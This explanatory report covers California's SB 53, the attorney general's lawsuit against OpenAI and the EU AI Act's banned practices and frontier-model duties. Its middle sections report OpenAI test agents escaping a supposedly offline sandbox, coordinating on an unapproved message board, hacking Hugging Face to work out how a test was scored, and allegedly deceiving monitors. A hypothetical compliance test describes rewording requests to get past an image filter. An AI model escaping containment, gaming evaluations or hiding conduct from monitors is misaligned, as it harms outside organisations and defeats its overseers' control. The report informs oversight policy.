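The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from another source, and from the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The damage must also come from a "single incident", so a thousand unrelated $2 million frauds by one model would probably not qualify, even though they would do $2 billion of damage in total.

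### How a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Previously, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment, unless a regulator could show that the company had deceived or harmed someone.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses to spot dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach.

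SB 53 gives companies the same reason to be vague as the FTC's rules on deception do. For example, one company might write that it won't release a model able to help a novice make a nerve agent until an outside laboratory has approved the safeguards, while another writes that it will "consider appropriate mitigations". If both then released such a model without outside approval, the first would have broken SB 53, but the second probably wouldn't have.

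A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a limit, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later, though a court might object if the old version was still on the company's website. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in the law's second month.

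OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for their legal duties, so their best-known policies may not be binding. But SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, so a court could decide that a company's better-known policy counts as one too. The law also bans developers from making misleading claims about managing catastrophic risk in any document, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

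### Reports and whistleblowers

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

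California's public records law doesn't apply to these documents. From January 2027, the office must give lawmakers and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises details of the incidents. Readers may learn that incidents happened but not which company was responsible, so customers and journalists will have little to act on.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have acted the same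 way anyway.

The law's whistleblower protections are hard to qualify for, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role isn't a covered employee. General California law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but it may not cover a warning about something dangerous but legal.

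SB 53's list of people a covered employee may tell doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. The law would therefore probably not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believed the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, even if they were right.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) summarises OpenAI's preliminary report on an incident in July 2026. The company was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype it didn't intend to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their guardrails for the test, and the test environment should have had no internet access. Without being told to, the models used a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the environment to reach the internet, then combined other flaws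 with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. There they obtained information that could help them cheat on the test.

In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored, rather than to find the answers.

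The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Because the 15-day deadline starts on discovery, it is of limited use when the developer finds out later than others do.

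### Why SB 53 did not cover it

The state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack doesn't fit neatly into any of them:

| Reportable incident | How the July attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | The agents were after test information, and nobody reported an injury |
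| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the definition is built around 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, again without reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but the state would have to show both the deception and the greater risk |

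The fourth category might still matter, because the state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. If the state can prove that this happened in July, or in one of the other cases in which OpenAI lost control, the company may have owed it a report. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether a report was required, because the duty to report falls on the developer.

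SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will get around their oversight. But when a model does so without deception, they must report it only if people are hurt or the damage is enormous. This requirement of serious harm lets near misses go unreported. In aviation, crews report near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are more common and often reveal the same faults.

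Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That description fits the July attack better, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. The bill would also have required developers to have a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. Newsom objected in 2024 that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

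OpenAI now also wants a stricter law. On 22 August it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The July attack fits that description well. The request covers only monitoring, so lawmakers would need a separate rule to make companies report what they find.

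Engadget calls this a "180" because OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024. That must mean SB 1047, since SB 53 didn't yet exist. Diario TI more carefully reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but didn't mention SB 53 by name.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

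OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Fortune reported at the time that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed.

When a regulated company writes its own rules, it can also become the main witness to what they mean, as OpenAI did with the disputed sentence in this case. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should treat a safety framework the same way.

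### The attorney general's case

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office's notice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), indicates that the office served a subpoena at the end of that month, although some news reports put it in October. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI and other companies separately.

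On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

The state brings its first claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also cites agents that allegedly gained administrator access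 to OpenAI's own critical systems, and others that, according to IBTimes UK, reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

The state also claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. Laws against hacking usually require someone to act knowingly, so OpenAI will probably answer that it didn't know what its agents were doing. This may be why the complaint emphasises foreseeability so heavily. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The court may have to decide how far knowing that a model is dangerous is enough when the company doesn't know that the model is attacking someone.

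The second claim is public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. California has applied nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

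Lead paint, however, was still on the walls of many houses, whereas OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over and that it has since fixed the cause. The state answers that the danger continues, because the company has lost control of its agents more than 80 times and is building more capable ones. The nuisance claim could depend heavily on what undisclosed records show about how serious those cases were.

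### What the state could win

The state is seeking court orders, profits, penalties and the return of money or property gained through unfair competition. At $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger figure. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

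The complaint's title cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, even though SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times the rate the state is seeking. To bring a claim under SB 53, the state would have to identify a specific failure to keep a specific commitment in OpenAI's framework, which is difficult without the company's records. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

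OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and to its stronger safeguards. His point has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three outside organisations. But a shared problem is a weak defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

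OpenAI acknowledges that its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The state still has to prove that the company misled anyone, knew enough to prevent the attack, or put growth ahead of safety.

California also has a lot of money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, the Associated Press reports. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand for answers about the July breach.

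### Who verifies what companies publish

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and 11 others that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026, examines how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. It starts from a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies check the claims.

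According to the study, much depends on California's early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A framework of general principles would give an official almost nothing to check. The study also calls for more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. Since working on the study, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

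ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is more sceptical about the "verify" half, arguing that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. The attorney general can use his general powers to demand documents, as he did with OpenAI, but usually only after a suspected failure.

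### Other state laws and California's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

Illinois's law, SB 315, comes closer to answering ARI's criticism because it requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require third-party safety audits. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states still disagree about key definitions and whom to cover, so a company may have to work out each state's requirements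 separately.

California has instead regulated the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations".

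Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may help reduce the developer's liability for harm. Illinois will require audits, while California will control who may perform them. The independence rule could make it awkward for Accenture to audit Anthropic's compliance with SB 53, because the two companies have business ties.

On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to bring forward some of these deadlines by about a year, and asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws. Their recommendations, published two days after the lawsuit, would change the basic design of SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists them:

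- The state, not each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut their models down.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

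Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that one way to impose the last of these would be to limit the computing power a company can devote to AI systems doing AI research. That would be easier to measure than self-improvement itself, though inspectors would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming on the same machines.

None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, thinks limits on self-improvement need to be in place within three to nine months. Even with a willing legislature, that is little time to write standards, find qualified testers and survive a lawsuit.

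### Whether federal law will override the states

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a Pentagon contract could exempt a company from some of its duties. If Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent system for reporting incidents, California can let developers report through that system instead. A developer that chose the federal system and then broke its rules would still be violating SB 53.

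Attempts to block state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal law. Wiblin considers such court challenges a bigger risk to California's rules than action by Congress.

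The November elections made Congress less likely to override California's law. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so an override would need at least 16 Democrats even if all 44 other senators supported it. But Trump could veto a strong federal law, and overturning his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

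The two sides might still agree to a deal in which Congress sets a national standard and the states give up their own laws. OpenAI has been promoting state laws as a basis for federal rules, an approach it calls reverse federalism. ARI objects that SB 53 is too weak to serve as the national standard. If Congress copied it and barred the states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits and California could lose its chance to order a shutdown.

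## The European Union's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans ten practices for everyone, whereas SB 53 leaves each developer to write most of its own limits. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The other two, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026. Breaches can lead to large fines, but most of the bans have conditions, and authorities gained the power to investigate only in August 2026.

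The bans apply to providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and to deployers, who use one in their work. They also cover providers that sell in Europe but are based elsewhere, under the scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

### The eight original bans

| Banned practice | When the ban applies | Exceptions |
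|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Hidden or deceptive techniques distort someone's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | None |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | A system distorts behaviour through someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm test | None |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to their conduct | None |
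| Crime prediction | The prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Helping a human assess someone whom objective facts already link to a crime |
| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras builds a facial recognition database | None |
| Reading emotions | A system infers emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
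| Sorting people by biometric data | A system infers race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live facial recognition and similar methods | Police use it in places open to the public | Three purposes, on strict conditions |

*Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis) counts four of these bans as unconditional because they have no exceptions, though three of them still depend on how the system affects people. The paper breaks the ban on manipulation into conditions, using the example of a chatbot that poses as a victim's friend to get money. For the ban to apply, the chatbot must use deception, the deception must impair the victim's decision, the victim must lose money, and the loss must be serious enough. A scam that costs one person €20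 would probably fail the last condition. The paper's computer code requires "extremely high" severity, while the Act requires only "significant harm", and neither sets a numerical threshold.

The ban on social scoring also covers less than its name suggests, though it is more precise than UNESCO's earlier advice against the practice. A council that refused someone housing because of their social media posts could be in breach, but a bank that scores loan applicants on how they repaid earlier loans generally would not be. The bank's software would be "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

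The same emotion recognition software can be legal or illegal depending on whom it analyses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of a call centre, which may use the software to detect anger in customers' voices but would break the ban by using it on the employees who answer the calls.

### How conditions narrow the bans on police

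A police force would break the ban on crime prediction if it used software to score residents by how likely they are to commit burglary, based solely on their age, nationality, address and type of car. The ban would not apply if detectives had a suspect's fingerprint from a burglary and used the software to help assess that person's involvement.

The ban is difficult to apply to a score that combines a person's profile with one relevant fact, such as an old conviction. The vendor can argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling, and an authority would have to decide whether that fact really affects the score. The White House's 2024 list for national security agencies had the same weakness. The ban also covers only predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't apply to a map of streets where burglaries are likely.

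Most systems that escape a ban through an exception are high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They should therefore face strict requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for police systems to December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore use crime prediction software that falls under an exception to the ban for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

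The ban on live facial recognition has much more detailed conditions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Suppose police want to scan a railway station for a missing child:

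1. National law must already permit this use. Without such a law, police can't use the technology for any of the three purposes.
2. The force assesses the effect on people's rights and registers the system in an EU database.
3. A court or independent authority approves this particular search, with limits on its time, place and target. In an emergency, police can begin first but must apply within 24 hours.
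4. Officers use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and a match alone can't justify a decision that harms someone legally.
5. The force notifies the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems.

If the court refuses, police must stop at once and delete the results.

These conditions are demanding, but they apply only to real-time identification. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Budapest Pride. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated Article 5, since joining a march isn't one of the listed crimes. Hungary's system compared still images that police submitted, so whether the ban applies depends largely on how quickly the results came back. If officers could act on a match during the march, the search would probably count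 as real-time identification. A search of the footage a week later would fall under the weaker high-risk rules.

The ban also covers only the use of live facial recognition by police. Companies can still develop and sell it.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same facial recognition system to an intelligence agency and a police force must still comply, because the exclusion doesn't cover products that also have a civilian use. None of the ten bans, including those on social scoring and scraping facial images, applies to an agency's use of a system made only for national security.

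The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines make this exemption harder to apply, because they treat in-house development as a way of "putting into service" a system, and the bans cover putting a system into service. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of deployers, but the company that supplied the system is still bound by the Act.

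Article 5 also contains none of the five red lines from the Beijing statement, although the EU places separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. During the Commission's first review of the list, one member state suggested considering a ban on AI intended to develop or distribute malware. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) rejects this for now because other laws, such as those on attacks against information systems, seem to cover the risk. Such a ban would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not built its models to distribute malware.

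### The two bans of December 2026

The ninth ban covers AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The tenth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations.

The definition of intimate material excludes a realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini if no intimate parts are visible, even if the picture is humiliating. It also excludes obvious cartoons. Removing more of a person's clothing in an existing nude photo counts as "manipulation", but brightening the photo does not. A medical or clothing app may show nudity if the person has agreed.

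The ninth of the ten bans doesn't cover images made with proper consent. The online guide *Chapter II* is therefore misleading about this ban when it warns companies that no consent can make a practice lawful once a ban applies.

A deployer breaks either new ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that accidentally gets a nude image from a badly protected tool is not in breach. A teenager at home who deliberately uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photo is usually not in breach either, because personal use is exempt. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that such conduct remains largely a matter for national criminal law. The company behind the app could still be liable under the Act.

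### Applying the test to a general image generator

Article 5(1a) prohibits selling a system whose intended purpose is to produce illegal pictures. It also prohibits selling a system if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A ban on the mere ability to produce them would have taken ordinary products off the market, because almost any capable image generator could do so if someone removed its protections.

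A hypothetical company sells an image generator for making adverts and holiday cards. Users can upload a photo and describe the changes they want. The company doesn't advertise the tool for undressing people or suggest that use in its menus or tutorials, so the first case doesn't apply. If the company had sold it as a way to undress strangers, the first case would apply and there would be no need to look further.

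The next test is whether the output is foreseeable and reproducible. It is clearly foreseeable, since users of other image generators have already made such images. To check reproducibility, testers upload photos of consenting volunteers. The tool refuses all 200 plain requests to remove clothing, but when the testers ask for a transparent swimsuit instead, it produces a realistic nude in 60 of 200 attempts. That 30% success rate makes the output reproducible, and rewording a request is not a technical modification.

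The company is therefore in breach unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the amending law, lists measures that could count:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- designing prompts safely and controlling the output
- checking users' prompts as the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restricting how people may use the system
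- detecting abuse
- acting on reports of illegal images

Suppose the company's only safeguard is a clause in its terms of use that forbids nude images of real people. William Fry thinks a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. So the company adds a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it, and the swimsuit trick now works in only 2 of 200 attempts.

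A 1% success rate may still be too high. If users try the trick 50,000 times a day, they will get 500 illegal images. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but the recital also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals can help a court interpret a law but can't override it, so the company shouldn't rely too heavily on the softer wording. Neither text sets an acceptable rate, but under the recital, safeguards should match the state of the art. If competitors' filters let through one attempt in 10,000, a rate of one in 100 will look inadequate.

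The company must also correct misuse that it notices or that others report. If a victim reports the swimsuit trick and it still works six months later, the company could be in breach even if its filter was among the best available at launch.

Downloadable models are harder to judge. An authority could reasonably decide that deleting one line of code to switch off the filter isn't a "significant technical modification", though retraining the model on pornographic images probably would be. The recital also makes some allowance for open-source releases in its standard for reasonable corrections, because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

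Testing for child sexual abuse material raises a further problem because deliberately producing it is normally a crime. Under another recital, legitimate testing may be lawful, but only where national law provides a defence. A company might therefore be able to test its safeguards in one country but risk prosecution for the same test in another.

When the European Parliament approved the new bans, Michael McNamara, a member who had helped lead the negotiations, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in its *AI Act* announcement. That is accurate for apps built to undress people without their consent, but for general image generators the ban works more like a duty to maintain good safeguards.

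### When enforcement began

Sources disagree on the date when authorities could first enforce Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the Commission's review gives 2 August 2026. The Commission's date is right for investigations, because the Act introduced its rules in stages:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties, and the deadline for countries to designate authorities |
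| 2 August 2026 | Authorities' powers to investigate AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |

The confusion comes from the staggered dates set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The chapters on governance and penalties began to apply in August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the investigative powers, has no early date, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. In *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, Simmons & Simmons reaches the same conclusion and considers it unlikely that regulators could have imposed penalties earlier, although it misnumbers the market surveillance chapter.

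For 18 months, including when Budapest Pride took place, the original bans were binding but regulators had no powers under the Act to investigate breaches. The Commission took the view in its guidelines that people could already rely on the bans in national courts, but people whose faces the police have scanned rarely know enough to sue.

### Who enforces the bans

National authorities handle most cases. A country may have separate authorities for different sectors, and Ireland has designated 15. Under the draft Irish law that the Future of Privacy Forum examined, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission would deal with emotion recognition at work. A person who isn't sure which kind of system harmed them could easily complain to the wrong office.

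The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing. It also has sole responsibility for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A small company that builds a nudification app on someone else's model would therefore normally answer to a national authority, whereas X would answer to the AI Office for its chatbot Grok.

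The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to give it access to a system, and enter and seal business premises in the EU. It can also accept a company's promise to change its conduct and make that promise legally binding, unlike the voluntary pledges made in Seoul and Paris. If a national authority asks it to investigate one of the systems it supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will.

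Anyone can complain to an authority, but the authority doesn't have to reach a decision on the complaint. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the Commission has a dedicated tool for complaints about systems under the AI Office, and that people can also take violations of the new bans directly to court.

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

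For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is whichever figure is lower. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million. If it grows slightly and no longer qualifies as medium-sized, the maximum rises to €35 million, or about 70% of its annual turnover. The 2026 amendments lowered the maximum fines for small mid-caps, the next size of company up, for most other breaches but not for banned practices.

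The Act caps fines but sets no standard amount for a breach. The fine must be proportionate, and the authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately and what it did to limit the harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also caps fines, at 4% of turnover for the most serious violations, and Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion in 2023 was a little over a quarter of that maximum.

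The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For the €2 billion company, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day. An authority can also take a system off the market, and a company with only one product could lose more from that than from any fine.

Two of the ten bans are aimed mainly at police work, but each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A country can therefore exempt its police from fines for illegal facial recognition.

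### What authorities have done so far

No decision under Article 5 appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum had found no enforcement action about a year after the bans began, which is unsurprising because the investigative powers were still six months away. The European Commission announced the next stage of enforcement on 31 July in its release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, four months before the new bans took effect. Proceedings that began in August could easily take longer than four months to produce a decision.

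Some countries also had no authority in place. Every member state was supposed to designate one by August 2025, but the Commission noted in its May 2026 review that countries were still doing so. It didn't specify how many of the 27 had finished, so there is no firm official count.

Regulators have acted more under other laws. Euronews (2026) reports that by early January 2026 Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children. The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. After the public reaction, X restricted Grok's ability to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

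That restriction covers pictures that the new ban leaves out, since revealing clothing doesn't necessarily expose intimate parts. For the same reason, no one can tell from the hourly figure how many of Grok's images would be illegal under Article 5 today. The Digital Services Act can cover a wider range of harmful content, but it regulates how a platform manages risk and doesn't ban the image generator.

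On 2 December, the day the new bans took effect, the Commission sent requests for information under the same law to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked what they had done to limit the spread of nudification apps and to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing.

Enforcing the ban through app stores makes sense because the makers of such apps may be small, anonymous or based outside Europe, which would make fines hard to enforce. For example, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI at least €90 million in total for collecting people's faces from the internet, a practice that Article 5 now also bans. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. A higher maximum fine wouldn't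 solve that problem. Apple and Google, however, have large European businesses to protect and can remove an app for everyone.

### Criticisms and the Commission's replies

Golpayegani and colleagues describe the language of Article 5 as vague and open to interpretation. It gives no figure for "significant harm", and a provider can't be sure how much objective evidence a crime prediction needs before it is no longer based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The Commission has responded with guidelines that contain many examples. These help with similar cases, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in its *Prohibited practices* guidance that each case needs its own assessment.

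The new bans have the same problem. The original guidelines don't cover them, and the Commission published draft guidance only on the day they took effect. It is accepting comments on the draft until 8 January 2027, so companies have to rely mainly on the law and its recitals for at least the first five weeks.

Critics also want fewer exceptions and a longer list. Several organisations asked the European Commission to ban emotion recognition in migration, where an officer might use it to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The Commission replied that it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there. But those rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody could yet have such evidence. Others asked for bans on addictive design. The Commission thinks the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation cover the worst cases, and consumer law and the Digital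 Services Act may cover others.

The Commission's figures overstate support for the current list. Of 547 responses to its consultation, just over 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who didn't answer the question about the list as satisfied with it, although some may have responded only to comment on the high-risk rules, the consultation's main subject.

The list is also slow to change. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by itself, but changing Article 5 takes a new law, which Golpayegani and colleagues warn can take several years. The stricter procedure makes sense because a ban removes a product from the market entirely, and elected legislators should arguably make that decision. The Commission must review the list of bans every year, but it didn't publish its first review until May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

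The two new bans came much faster than critics had feared. The EU signed them into law in July 2026, six months after the Grok scandal, and they took effect in December. They had the unusual advantage of a bill already under way, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the Act. Members of the European Parliament and national governments added the bans to it. Without such a bill, lawmakers who wanted another ban would first need the Commission to propose one.

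## The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act bans some practices, but its separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models do not list forbidden abilities. A developer must work out how its model could cause large-scale harm, keep that risk acceptable, and show the European Commission how it does so. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does in its own safety framework, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate that judgement and impose fines.

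### Which models and which duties

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

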